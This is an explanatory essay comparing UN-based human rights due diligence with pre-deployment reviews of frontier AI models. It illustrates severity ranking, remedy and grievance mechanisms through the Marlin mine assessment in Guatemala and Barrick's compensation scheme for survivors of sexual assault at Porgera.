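# Human rights due diligence and the review of frontier AI models before deployment

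## How companies assess harm to human rights, and how AI developers decide to release a model

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company finds out whose rights it may harm, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. It comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles for governments and businesses. Developers of the most capable AI models use a deployment review to decide whether and how to release a new model. Both procedures aim to catch harm early, but due diligence begins with the people a company may affect, while a deployment review begins with what the model can do.

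### The responsibility to respect rights

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor who served as the UN's special representative on business and human rights, spent six years on research and consultation before the UN Human Rights Council endorsed his principles on 16 June 2011. The principles have three parts: states must protect people from abuse by others, including companies; companies must respect human rights; and victims of abuse must have access to remedy. The principles create no new international law. Human rights treaties generally place no direct legal duties on companies, so a company's liability depends largely on national law. But the responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond legal compliance, so a company should meet the international standard even where a country's law falls below it or isn't enforced.

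"Respect" has a fairly modest meaning here. A company should avoid infringing other people's rights and should address the harms in which it has a part, but it does not have to do further good, such as building schools. Under the UN's later interpretive guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an adverse impact occurs when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a right. A mine that pollutes a village's water supply, for example, has an adverse impact on the right to safe drinking water. Building a school would not make up for that impact, because the UN allows no equivalent of a carbon offset for harm to rights.

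The rights in question are, at a minimum, those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two UN covenants that turned it into treaty law, and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. A company cannot consider only the rights that seem relevant to its industry. It can put at risk even rights that seem to concern only states, such as the right to a fair trial, if it obstructs evidence or interferes with witnesses.

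### The four steps of due diligence

The steps are to assess, act, track and communicate.

Assessment covers harms that have already happened and harms that might. Under Principle 18, a company studies the human rights situation before it starts a project, identifies whom the project may affect, lists the rights at stake and predicts how the project could damage those rights. The people at risk, called rightsholders, need not be customers or users. The company should consult them directly where it can, because outsiders misjudge the size of a harm. The United Nations gives the example of land that an indigenous community owns but does not farm. A company may see the loss of this land as minor and fixable with a payment or a substitute plot, while the community may be losing a place central to its traditions and beliefs.

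In a large company, the people who assess harm often work separately from the people whose decisions cause it, so Principle 19 calls for clear responsibility for acting on the findings, assigned at the right level and supported by a budget and oversight. The company then tracks whether its response worked, using numerical and other indicators and feedback from rightsholders. Finally, it communicates what it has done. If its operations carry a risk of severe harm, it should report formally, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its response is adequate. It may withhold information that would endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. This exception is easy to overuse, and the United Nations cautions companies against using blanket assumptions about such risks as an excuse not to report.

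A human rights impact assessment is narrower than due diligence and forms only part of its first step. It may cover one site, product, market or decision. The consultancy BSR carries out many of these assessments for technology companies. Its *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) describes a process in which the assessor sets the scope, secures the cooperation of the teams concerned, gathers evidence, interviews staff and outsiders, goes through the list of rights one by one to identify harms, ranks those harms and recommends action. Due diligence continues after the assessment ends, because the company has to carry out the recommendations, check whether they helped, and look again when circumstances change. The United Nations expects new assessments before a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch or a change of policy, when social tensions rise,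 and periodically throughout the activity.

### Severity, and which harm comes first

A company may face more harms than it can tackle at once. Principle 24 tells it to start with the most severe, and with those that delay would make impossible to repair. The official commentary to the UN Guiding Principles names three components of severity, and the interpretive guide defines them:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is for those who suffer it.
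- **Scope** is the number of people whom the harm affects or will affect.
- **Irremediability** is any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

Money can remedy a harm only so far as it restores what the person lost. A payment can replace a ruined harvest but cannot give back lost sight. A harm can count as severe on one component of severity alone, although graver or more widespread harms are usually harder to undo. Delay can also make a harm harder to undo. An unfairly dismissed worker may have to move away to find another job, which makes reinstatement much more difficult.

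Likelihood, the chance that a potential harm will occur, is separate from severity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes its own guidance on responsible business, judges the significance of a risk by both, but gives severity more weight where human rights are at stake. It gives the example of a power plant, where precautions against a natural disaster may come first even if the disaster is unlikely, because people could die.

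An invented case shows how much these definitions matter. A gold mine has found two problems and has one engineering crew free this month. There is a 20% chance that the ventilation in its ore-testing laboratory will fail, and if it does, mercury vapour will leave five technicians with permanent nerve damage. Dust from the mine's road is giving 5,000 townspeople sore eyes and coughs, which clear up within days once a truck wets the road.

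BSR rates each component on a five-level scale, to which an assessor can attach scores from 1 to 5. Taking everyone who lives or works near the mine as the relevant population, the scores might look like this:

| | Mercury vapour | Road dust |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 5 | 5,000 |
| Scope | 1 | 5 |
| Scale | 5 | 1 |
| Irremediability | 5 | 1 |
| **Severity (sum of the three)** | **11** | **7** |
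| Likelihood | 2 (20%) | 5 (already happening) |

The road dust affects a thousand times as many people as the laboratory's faulty ventilation, but the crew should go to the laboratory first because the harm there is more severe. Severity only sets the order, and the company remains responsible for every harm it has identified, including the dust. If someone can drive a water truck while the engineers repair the ventilation, the mine should do both.

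Conventional risk management commonly multiplies severity by likelihood, which here gives 22 for the vapour and 35 for the dust, so the crew would go back to the road. The United Nations rejects that result because a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe harm lower priority. BSR adds likelihood to severity instead, which keeps the vapour ahead by 13 to 12. But if the chance of failure had been 5%, the likelihood score would have fallen to 1 and the two harms would have tied, so even addition can let a low probability reduce the priority of a severe harm. The approach closest to the UN's text is to rank harms by severity first, then use likelihood to order those of similar severity.

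The mine would get yet another answer if it asked how much each problem could cost the company. Suppose the technicians are contract workers whose claims would total $200,000, while townspeople angry about the dust could block the road and cost the company $3 million. An ordinary corporate risk register would put the dust first. The UN Guiding Principles instead focus on the risks that a company's operations pose to people, and a company may include due diligence in its general risk management only if the combined system covers those risks. There is a strong reason for this. A harm tends to cost a company little when its victims are few or poor, or have no working court to go to, so a ranking by corporate cost would give the least protection to the people least able to protect themselves. The United Nations also rules out a simple cost-benefit test that weighs the cost of preventing harm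 against the cost of being held to account for it.

The scores deserve only limited confidence, though. The UN gives no formula for weighing scope against scale. The dust and the vapour tie at 6 each on those two components, so irremediability decides which ranks higher. Permanence also counts twice, because the top level of BSR's rating for scale is already reserved for irreversible harm. If the dust caused serious illness that treatment might or might not reverse, it would score 3 for scale and 3 for irremediability, and its total would rise to 11, level with the vapour. The scores also depend heavily on which population the company chooses, because BSR's sample rating for scope measures the share of the relevant population that a harm reaches. Five technicians are a tiny fraction of the district, but they may be the whole staff of the laboratory, in which case their scope score could rise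 from 1 to 5. BSR describes the assessment of human rights impacts as "more of an art than a science". A company can easily use the criteria to rank a maiming above a cough, but they help much less when it has to compare a moderate harm to many people with a grave harm to a few.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

Once a company has ranked its harms, what it must do about each depends on how it is involved. It may cause a harm through its own actions or failures to act, or contribute to one, for instance by enabling or encouraging someone else to do the damage. It may also do neither but be directly linked to the harm, because a business partner causes it in connection with the company's operations, products or services. The United Nations gives examples of all three from ordinary commerce, and BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) adds examples from generative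 AI.

| Involvement | Ordinary example | AI example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race | A security firm builds an AI surveillance tool and uses it to watch political dissidents | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide remedy if it has occurred |
| Contribute | An internet company gives user data to a government, which uses it to prosecute dissidents | A data supplier knowingly sells a developer training data full of discriminatory material | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use leverage to reduce what harm remains, and provide or cooperate in remedy |
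| Directly linked | A clothing supplier breaks its contract and has children do embroidery at home | A developer releases a well-protected chatbot, and malicious users get round the protections to spread disinformation | Use leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; it may help with remedy but need not provide it |

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. It can come from contract terms, the share of a supplier's business that the company represents, or joint pressure with other buyers. A company should use its leverage, or try to gain some if it has none. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people. If the relationship is crucial to the business because no reasonable alternative exists, the company may stay for a time. The more severe the abuse, the faster the company needs to see change.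 While it stays, it must be able to show its continuing efforts and must accept the consequences, including legal ones.

A company has a duty to provide remedy if it contributes to a harm, but not if it is only directly linked to the harm. The boundary is blurred, and BSR treats the categories as points on a continuum along which a company can move, depending partly on the quality of its due diligence. A developer that knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing may be contributing to it, rather than only being linked to it. This weakens the incentive for companies to avoid the duty to provide remedy by not assessing harms.

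Remedy means making good a harm, and the word covers both the process and the result. It can be an apology, restitution, compensation, rehabilitation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Courts and regulators may add punishment, such as fines. A company that recognises it has caused or contributed to a harm must provide remedy or cooperate in a legitimate process that does. According to the United Nations, a company that fails to do this has by definition not respected human rights, however good its precautions were. The victims' view of what would be an effective remedy matters as well as the company's, and if the two sides cannot agree, they may need a mediator or a court. In many cases, the company denies responsibility. It then has no duty to provide remedy itself until a court or similar body obliges it to, although the UN encourages it to negotiate. To deal with complaints early,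 companies should also set up or join a grievance mechanism, which is a complaints process that affected people can use without going to court. The UN's principles set out tests of quality for these mechanisms.

### How a developer decides to release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer typically tests it before release under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company looks for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first such policy in September 2023. The successive versions show fairly clearly what a deployment review involves.

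The review starts with capability tests. In model evaluations, testers run the model on set tasks and measure what it can do. In red teaming, they attack it to find ways to make it misbehave or give dangerous help. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided this stage into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one, leading to a formal decision on whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

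The developer next examines its safeguards, which include measures against misuse of the released model and security measures against theft of the model itself. In Anthropic's original scheme, each capability level required a set of protections. The research organisation GovAI reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

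The next step is to judge the risk that remains. The early policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, whereas BSR rejects "risk tolerance", meaning accepting some risk and doing little about it, where human rights are concerned. The two approaches are closer in practice, since BSR concedes that perfect mitigation is impossible and allows companies to deal with severe harms first. A second difference, which may be more fundamental, concerns what competitors are doing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, highlights the distinction between the absolute risk a model poses and the marginal risk it adds when competitors' models are already dangerous. Anthropic aims to be candid about both, but the UN's account of contribution makes no allowance for competitors' actions.

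Someone must also sign off, and Anthropic committed in its first policy to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Since April 2026, it has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, request external review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

The last element is a published report. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, sets out what Risk Reports must contain, how Anthropic publishes them with redactions, and how outsiders review them. These reports appear every three to six months and give an overall picture of risk. As thezvi describes them, they cover threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about), evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions. Regular reports resemble continuing due diligence more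 than a single check before launch does.

Pre-deployment review resembles human rights due diligence only in part. In guidance on AI published in February 2026, the OECD finds that companies can meet many of the expectations of due diligence by following existing AI risk frameworks, but that those frameworks deal less fully with stakeholder engagement and remedy, the parts of the process in which affected people have a say. A developer can run every test without these parts, but it must first choose the tests. It has to decide that mass death is a harm to look for before it can write an evaluation for help with biological weapons, and it needs some view of how much injury, and to whom, would be too much before it can set a threshold for stopping a release. A deployment review therefore depends on an earlier decision about whom and what to protect, which leaves open who should make that decision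 and by what criteria.

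## Deciding who is affected: the Marlin gold mine in Guatemala

The Marlin mine produced gold and silver in the highlands of north-western Guatemala from 2005 to 2017. It lay across the municipalities of San Miguel Ixtahuacán, home to Mam Maya, and Sipacapa, home to the Sipakapense, a distinct Maya people. A local company, Montana Exploradora, ran the mine, and the Canadian mining company Goldcorp owned Montana from 2006. Between 2008 and 2010, a team of consultants tried to establish how the mine had affected people's rights. They only partly succeeded, because many of the mine's strongest critics refused to speak to them and because nobody had recorded what life was like before the mine opened.

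A group of Goldcorp's shareholders, including two Swedish national pension funds, sent representatives to Guatemala in early 2008 and then asked for an independent human rights impact assessment, which Goldcorp agreed to pay for. Under a memorandum that the two sides signed that March, a three-person steering committee ran the process, with one member each from Guatemalan civil society, the investors and the company. The people living around the mine had no representative of their own on the committee. The committee set the scope and timetable and chose the assessors, a Vancouver consultancy called On Common Ground. International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation in London, agreed to review their work.

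### How the assessors chose whom to study

*Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (Joyce, Cabrera and colleagues, 2010) describes three geographic rings around the mine. The innermost contained four adjacent communities that had sold land to the mine. The next contained other neighbouring communities and those downstream, and the outermost covered both municipalities. The assessors then gave priority to people near the mine or its facilities, including its roads, and to people whose contact with the company directly affected their rights, including employees, contractors and people in company-funded projects. They added groups as interviews revealed them, but left out the mine's suppliers and customers unless there was strong evidence of a problem there.

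Distance is a sensible first test of who a mine affects, since polluted water, dust and blasting mostly harm the neighbours, but it works less well for harms that arise elsewhere. In January 2005, protesters in Sololá, well outside both municipalities, had been blocking a shipment of mining equipment for 40 days. About 1,200 soldiers and 400 police opened fire, killing Raúl Castro Bocel and injuring at least 20 others, according to CNCA's *Goldcorp Inc.'s Marlin Mine* (2023), a case study by a coalition of Canadian civil society groups. The assessors examined this killing, but the three rings alone would not have included it.

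The assessors organised the study around seven issues that people had raised: consultation, environment, labour, land acquisition, economic and social investment, security, and access to remedy. Conflict was the most common concern, mentioned by 53% of the people they spoke to, compared with 39% for water quality and 25% for fair prices and informed decisions in land sales. These percentages measure how many people worry about a problem, not how severe it is, so a grave harm to a few families could easily be left off the list. Land prices ranked only twentieth, yet the assessors' most drastic recommendation was about land.

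The team reviewed over 700 documents. Between November 2008 and June 2009, it held 189 individual interviews, nine group interviews with 84 people and ten focus groups with 95 people.

### Threats, refusals and a change of name

The assessors originally planned for local people to help design and oversee the study. They spent more than 180 days in Guatemala, over 80 of them in the two municipalities, partly to look for local organisations that would join them. Meanwhile, a national debate over mining law was growing more heated, and the assessment became a proxy for it. The assessors held meetings to ask community authorities whether and how they wanted to take part, and these meetings increasingly led to conflict and threats of violence. The assessors concluded that their work was deepening the divisions and could endanger participants.

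In May 2009, the steering committee accepted a narrower study based on personal interviews and small focus groups. In San Miguel, willing local leaders identified and invited participants. The assessors found no leaders willing to do this in Sipacapa. Only 35 of the 213 local participants lived in Sipacapa, and about ten of those worked at the mine. The organisations most opposed to the mine turned down the assessors' invitations, and some leaders urged others to stay away.

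The committee also dropped the peer review because the scope had changed, so the study lost its main outside check just as its method became weaker. The assessors and the committee agreed to call the study a "human rights assessment" instead of a "human rights impact assessment", since a full account of impacts would need further work.

The people who did take part were not representative of those at risk. Of the 316 participants Joyce and colleagues sort into groups, 153 were current or former workers, managers, contractors, or people involved in the programmes of the mine's own foundation. Only nine are listed as land sellers or relocated families, and six as other community members. The true imbalance may be smaller, because the assessors put each person in only one group and a mine worker might also have sold land. Still, many participants had a reason to want the mine to stay open. Some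 employees may have feared for their jobs, and every participant asked for anonymity.

The assessors note that only a small percentage of the nearly 350 people they spoke to proposed closing the mine, but this observation is hard to use because the groups that wanted closure had mostly refused to talk to them. Opponents had made their position clear elsewhere. Sipacapa voted almost unanimously against the mine in June 2005, although Guatemala's Constitutional Court later ruled that the vote was not binding. In December 2009, a local group called the San Miguel Defence Front (FREDEMI) filed a complaint with Canada's National Contact Point (2011), which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for companies. The group said it was seeking the mine's closure.

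At Marlin, the direct consultation that the UN Guiding Principles call for put people at risk, and some of them rejected the whole exercise. When people refuse to take part, an assessor can at least treat the refusal as evidence that they do not accept the process, and look for their views in votes, complaints and court cases. Joyce and colleagues did part of this. They acknowledged that they had not fully included the views of the Sipakapense or of local groups critical of the mine, and warned that their findings might understate some of the harm.

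### Judging the mine without a baseline

A baseline is a record of conditions before a project begins. Without one, an assessor can see that a family is poor or a child is ill, but can't easily tell whether the project made matters worse. Marlin had no baseline for human rights or related social conditions, and Montana had kept poor records of its activities. The assessors believed land sales had left some families better off and others unable to maintain their standard of living. They couldn't say how many were in each group, because Montana had never studied the sellers' circumstances before or after the sales.

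So the assessors often asked instead whether Montana had policies and procedures that would have prevented the alleged harm, and whether it had followed them. Their scale of findings distinguished an "infringement", where the company's actions had demonstrably made someone's human rights situation worse, from a "failure to respect", where its inaction had caused harm or created the potential for it. The assessors could therefore find a failure to respect wherever precautions were missing, even if they could not measure the result.

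Residents near the mine had complained since 2006 about cracks in their houses, and Montana had denied any possible responsibility. It had not done the baseline studies or monitoring needed to trace damage from blasting and heavy traffic. Later studies did not prove that the mine had caused the cracks, but they eliminated every other reasonable explanation. Joyce and colleagues found that Montana had failed to respect the rights to adequate housing and property, and told it to repair or rebuild the houses or compensate the owners.

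This approach stops a company from escaping criticism just because it never collected the data, but a check of policies cannot show how many people a mine has hurt or how badly, so it gives little basis for ranking harms by severity. The assessors also used a compliance tool from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and judged 243 of its questions relevant to the mine. The tool rated a question red if every indicator under it showed non-compliance, green if every indicator showed compliance, and yellow otherwise. It rated 217 of the 243 questions yellow, so Montana could tell that nearly everything needed attention but not which problems to address first.

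Nobody can fully reconstruct a baseline afterwards, so a developer that wants to know how an AI model has affected people would also need to decide what to measure, and among whom, before releasing it.

### What the assessors found

The assessors could reach firmer conclusions where they had good access. Because they could speak to employees and managers and read company files, they found, for example, that Montana had retaliated against workers who tried to form a union in 2006. They thought their poor access in Sipacapa did the most damage to their work on consultation and land.

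The Guatemalan state was partly at fault for the problems with consultation. In 1996, it ratified an International Labour Organization convention that requires governments to consult indigenous peoples about projects affecting them, but it never set up a proper system for doing so. Montana consulted extensively, but without directly involving the government and without independent oversight. Joyce and colleagues judged this a failure to respect indigenous peoples' rights. They also criticised Montana for not treating the Sipakapense as a people distinct from the Mam, a mistake about who its rightsholders were that the company had made long before the assessment.

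Montana had bought more than 600 parcels of land, and the assessors found no forced resettlement. Montana paid a consistent price that was originally above the market rate, but it had not kept promises of jobs, contracts and community projects that had helped persuade people to sell. The assessors classed this failure as an infringement of the right to own property. They could not verify allegations of coercion, but found that Montana had no adequate safeguards against it and no procedure to ensure that women consented to a sale. Montana had negotiated with individual sellers, although indigenous communities may have collective rights over land and shared resources such as firewood. A legal process that turned rights of use into full ownership risked extinguishing those collective rights.

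The assessors therefore called for an immediate halt to all land acquisition, exploration and expansion until the state had taken an effective part in consultation and the communities had reached agreements on future purchases. This recommendation did not depend on proof of past harm. There was good reason to stop before the facts were established, because further purchases could make collective claims harder to restore.

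Montana had improved most clearly in security. In 2005, when Castro Bocel died and an off-duty security guard murdered a local resident, the company had no policies for dealing with soldiers, police or private guards. It later began to apply the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, an international code for companies in mining and similar industries. Most people the assessors interviewed in 2009 said the private guards behaved properly. But the assessors also found that Montana repeatedly left complaints about land, rights of way or the environment unresolved until they grew into confrontations.

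The company's grievance mechanism did little to prevent this. Community members and independent outsiders had no part in designing it, investigating complaints or deciding them. Montana had not pressed the state to investigate alleged abuses by police and soldiers, but its involvement in criminal cases put it in the position of pressing for investigations of community members. By the end of 2009, at least 15 residents faced criminal charges or had gone to trial. The assessors recommended redesigning the mechanism to give an independent third party the final decision, and creating a commission to settle old grievances.

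### What Goldcorp did next

According to Goldcorp's *Marlin*, a company web page about the closed mine, Goldcorp considered each recommendation and published its first response on 30 June 2010. It issued updates in October 2010, April 2011 and June 2017. In 2014, it introduced a management system that made respect for human rights an explicit part of its business processes, as the assessors had urged.

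The final update came out in the same month as BSR's *Marlin Mine at Closure* (2017), a review of Goldcorp's commitments in response to the assessment. The assessors had suggested a follow-up impact assessment about every three years, but Goldcorp lists no update for the six years before the mine closed. A review at closure can still influence the clean-up, but it is too late to change how the company runs the mine.

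Civil society groups reported that Goldcorp had completed only 24 of 42 recommendations by the time the mine closed. CNCA, which cites the figure, describes the 42 as recommendations for mine closure. This is probably a mistake, since only about five of the more than 60 recommendations that Joyce and colleagues list by issue deal mainly with closure. The 42 may be a selection that covers other issues too. A simple count also gives more training for guards the same weight as a halt in land purchases. CNCA reports that Goldcorp did not halt the purchases, and calls this a key failure. Mines and Communities' *Goldcorp fights off calls for indigenous consent* (2010) reports that, days after the assessment came out, Goldcorp also rejected a shareholder resolution asking it to apply free, prior and informed consent at its projects. Evidence from one mine can't show how often companies act on such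 findings.

Completed recommendations are also only a rough guide to whether people were better off. In 2017, FREDEMI alleged that the mine had made ten springs disappear and cracked the homes of 500 families. CNCA repeats these claims but has not verified them. In 2010, the assessors found no evidence that Montana had infringed the right to water, but they said they could not fully address complaints about springs without a more complete survey of local water sources. Montana had not done this survey in the five years since an earlier review identified the gap.

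### Did the assessment legitimise the mine?

Critics quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Goldcorp Inc's Pre-determined Human Rights Impact Assessment to proceed in Guatemala* predicted that the consultants' work would "serve to legitimize" Marlin. Rights Action, an activist group, makes a fuller case in *Goldcorp's "Fundamentally and Irrevocably Flawed and Unacceptable" 'Human Rights Impact Assessment'* (2010), a release that reprints two letters from 2008. In the first letter, Rights Action pointed out that the request for proposals gave the study's main objective as helping Goldcorp "to continue operating profitably in Guatemala". It argued that a study with this aim could not fairly consider closing the mine. Parties that profited from the mine held two of the three seats on the steering committee, and the mine kept running during the assessment.

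The second letter came from the campaign group MiningWatch Canada, which objected that the investors had never sought the communities' consent. It thought the study could do harm even if the assessors were honest, because a company that agrees to a study wins praise that eases the pressure on it to meet the communities' actual demands.

The assessors could answer some of these criticisms. At the start, they and the peer reviewer had the study's objective rewritten to state that it would examine the mine's effects on human rights and was not meant to make Goldcorp more profitable. Goldcorp had no say over the findings and no right to edit the report. The steering committee kept one piece of factual information confidential, but Joyce and colleagues say this did not affect the findings. The severity of the report supports the assessors' claim to independence. None of this answers the complaint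 about consent, because the communities had no say in whether the study should happen or who should run it.

Replying to a critic, Goldcorp (2012) encouraged readers to consult the 2010 assessment and said it had been "diligent" in implementing the recommendations. The critics' prediction was partly right, since Goldcorp was using the assessment to defend its reputation. But campaigners could use it too, and CNCA draws on its findings to argue that Canada should make due diligence compulsory.

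There is less evidence that the assessment kept the mine open. On 20 May 2010, three days after the assessment was published, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend operations. The government carried out its own review, kept the mine open and declared in July 2011 that it complied with the law. In December 2011 the Commission withdrew its request. Goldcorp attributes the government's decision to an official investigation and says that independent analyses of water samples supported it. CNCA objects that the government never published the 23 studies it claimed to have reviewed. Neither account describes the assessment as a factor in the decision.

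Giving the communities a seat on the steering committee would have met one of the critics' objections. It would probably not have satisfied those who wanted the mine to close, because Goldcorp had promised only to publish a response and an action plan, and could still reject any recommendation.

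## Paying survivors of violence at the Porgera mine

Goldcorp's assessors urged the company to redesign its complaints process and settle old grievances. Barrick Gold, another Canadian mining company, set up a scheme to pay victims directly. The scheme gave money and services to about 120 women whom guards and other staff had sexually assaulted at the company's gold mine in Porgera, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Two teams later evaluated the scheme and disagreed about whether the women received enough.

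The mine opened in 1989, and Barrick became its majority owner in 2006. Many people nearby had little land left to farm and searched the mine's waste dumps for gold. Women said that guards, sometimes in groups of five or more, caught them there, beat them and raped them. A local group said in 2006 that it had evidence of rapes. In 2008, Barrick's chief executive wrote to local leaders that they themselves knew such allegations "to be untrue", according to EarthRights International, a US-based organisation whose lawyers later represented some of the women. Barrick began an internal investigation in 2010, called its results "disturbing" in early 2011 and announced a remedy scheme that October.

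### The tests for a grievance mechanism

Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles sets eight criteria for a company grievance mechanism. It should be:

- legitimate, so that its intended users trust it;
- accessible, so that they know about it and get help if they need it;
- predictable, with a clear procedure and timetable;
- equitable, so that they have the information and advice to take part on fair terms;
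- transparent about the progress of cases and its overall performance;
- compatible with human rights in its outcomes;
- a source of lessons for preventing further harm;
- based on dialogue with its users, including about its design.

The United Nations adds that a company cannot legitimately be the only one to decide a complaint against it. If the two sides can't agree, an independent third party should decide. The complaint mechanism also should not block access to the courts.

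These mechanisms exist mainly to catch problems before they grow, so they are not well suited to handling cases of gang rape. *Righting Wrongs?* (Knuckey and Giannini, 2015), a study by law clinics at Columbia and Harvard, advises companies to be extremely cautious about using them for grave crimes.

### How the scheme worked

Barrick designed and funded the scheme, created a local non-profit association to oversee it, and hired Cardno, an Australian development contractor, to run it. Cardno's staff took claims in Porgera from late 2012 to May 2013, usually opening the office for up to two weeks at a time. They considered later claims case by case. They relied on word of mouth instead of advertising because a woman could face violence at home if her family learned she had been raped.

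A woman qualified for the scheme if a current or former employee of the mine had sexually assaulted her, normally between 1990 and 2010. The scheme excluded people whom guards had beaten or shot, and the families of people whom guards had allegedly killed.

A Cardno officer helped each woman prepare a statement and then assessed whether it was believable. If the police or an investigator hired by Barrick had already looked into the assault, the officer presumed the claim was legitimate. Otherwise the officer considered whether the account was consistent, how the woman had first reported the assault and whether anything supported her account, but did not have to apply a court's standard of evidence. Women could lodge claims "without requiring proof or evidence", as Barrick has said, but they still had to convince the assessors. An outside expert, a former chief magistrate, then decided each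 claim, and women could appeal. Knuckey and Giannini found no sign that Barrick influenced decisions on individual claims.

By June 2015, women had lodged 253 claims, and the assessors had accepted 137. Of the accepted claims, 119 ended in a settlement, and 11 women withdrew to negotiate separately. The few remaining claims lapsed, for instance because the claimant had died. Barrick has not published the specific reasons for rejecting claims, so outsiders can't judge whether the test was too strict.

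To value the claims, Barrick had a law firm look up what courts in Papua New Guinea had awarded for rape. Awards at the upper end were 20,000 to 25,000 kina. Barrick described this as a minimum, but in practice it became the usual amount. By Barrick's figures, the average package was worth 23,630 kina, about $9,250 at the time, although some signed agreements show totals nearer 20,000 kina. Cash made up 15,000 kina of the package, or about $5,900, which is why Columbia Law School's press release *Righting Wrongs?* (2015) says that most women were offered less than $6,000 in compensation. The rest typically covered medical care, counselling, a short business course and three years of school fees for the woman's children.

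Barrick had promised individual packages, but nearly all were alike, even though some women had been raped repeatedly or had lasting injuries. Early on, women understood that Cardno was offering them chickens and second-hand clothes to start small businesses, and many took this as an insult. Some asked for compensation in line with local custom, under which someone who does serious harm pays a large sum. According to EarthRights, the scheme's advisory panel accepted that the women had suffered horrific abuse but refused the request, suggesting that such payments would not respect the women's dignity.

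In return for a package, each woman signed a waiver promising never to bring a civil claim against Barrick in any country over the sexual violence. The agreement expressed regret but admitted no liability. In June 2013, after criticism, Barrick amended the waiver to make clear that it did not cover criminal cases (Barrick, *A summary of recent changes to the Porgera Remediation Framework*, 2013). In July 2013, the UN's human rights office said that companies should avoid waivers as far as possible, but that international standards do not forbid them outright.

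Barrick argued that it needed finality and should not have to pay twice for the same injury. Knuckey and Giannini propose letting women sue and deducting the package's value from any later award. This would prevent double payment but would not give the company finality.

The scheme provided a local lawyer to advise claimants. Barrick funded her pay and she worked in the scheme's office, and several women thought she worked for Barrick or Cardno. She told women they could go to court but did not advise them on whether a lawsuit abroad was feasible. EarthRights said she did not press for the remedies the women wanted. Barrick also offered to help pay for an outside lawyer, but nobody accepted. Some of the women who signed the agreement could not read it.

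### What eleven women with their own lawyers obtained

EarthRights represented several dozen women in the scheme. Eleven of them refused their packages, and EarthRights prepared to sue. In April 2015, before EarthRights had filed a case, Barrick settled with the eleven women and with three other people whose claims concerned deaths. The terms are confidential, but people in Porgera widely reported that each of the eleven women received about 200,000 kina, more than eight times the average package.

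Women who had already settled then protested and asked for another 180,000 kina each. "They were raped just like us," one told the clinics. That June, Barrick offered them 30,000 kina each and said the payment would "broadly bring" the two groups into line, which EarthRights disputes. EnviroSociety's *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits?* (2016) puts the new total at around 50,000 kina, a quarter of what the women were seeking.

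The comparison between the two groups is imperfect, because nobody has confirmed the larger sum and the women who held out may have had stronger cases. But bargaining power also seems to have mattered, since the other women received a second payment of 30,000 kina even though the harm to them had not changed since the first. Having a lawyer was probably not enough, because EarthRights had clients inside the scheme too and the advisory panel still turned down their requests for more. The eleven women could credibly threaten to sue, which the others could no longer do after signing the waiver. The others could still embarrass Barrick in public, and this more than doubled their packages, but they still received far less than the eleven.

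### Two evaluations, one of them funded by Barrick

Knuckey and Giannini's team conducted more than 130 interviews between 2011 and 2015 with women who had accepted packages, refused them or never applied, and with guards, police and officials. If interviewees didn't mention the scheme's good points, the team asked about them. It checked accounts against medical reports and signed agreements where it could. The interviewees were not a random sample. The clinics had also been investigating and publicising abuses at Porgera since 2006, partly with EarthRights.

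They concluded that the scheme gave many women a remedy they would otherwise have been unlikely to get, and that some of them valued being heard. But they found it deeply flawed. Barrick had consulted experts on its design but had not adequately consulted survivors, and the company had required a waiver from women who saw no other way to get anything.

The second evaluation came from Enodo Rights, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. *Pillar III on the Ground* (Aftab, 2016), a set of slides by the firm's founder, lists 26 indicators based on the UN Guiding Principles and international law. Enodo interviewed Barrick, Cardno, experts, and successful and unsuccessful claimants, under an external committee. In its *Letter to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre*, Enodo says it hired a human rights lawyer from the Highlands to interview survivors, including women in remote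 villages whom the scheme had missed. It also published survey answers from 62 women who had taken part.

Barrick paid for this review and chose the reviewer, Enodo, although the UN's human rights office had recommended finding one whom the claimants also considered credible. MiningWatch Canada called the review biased in *Barrick Consultant Delivers Biased Report on Inequitable Remedy Mechanism for Rape Victims*. But Enodo's findings were mixed. The extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Executive Summary* (2016) praises Barrick's design and calls the remedies "equitable, even generous, under international law". It also finds that the process failed to protect claimants, who did not understand it, and that many ended up "disaffected, stigmatized and abused". Barrick later cited the favourable finding to defend the payments.

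Both evaluations found that the payments had exposed women to new violence. Relatives threatened or beat some of them and took the money. Enodo partly blamed campaigners, who had publicised the scheme and supported the women's demand for cash against the advice of local experts on sexual violence. EarthRights International replied that the women were entitled to decide for themselves, and that a visit it made with other groups had led about 30 more women to claim. Enodo's own fieldwork partly supports this reply. In one community, it found 13 women who believed they had valid claims but had heard about the scheme too late, and it concluded that keeping the scheme quiet had not made claimants safer. Barrick could have done more to protect women without refusing them cash, for example by staggering payments or helping those in danger move away.

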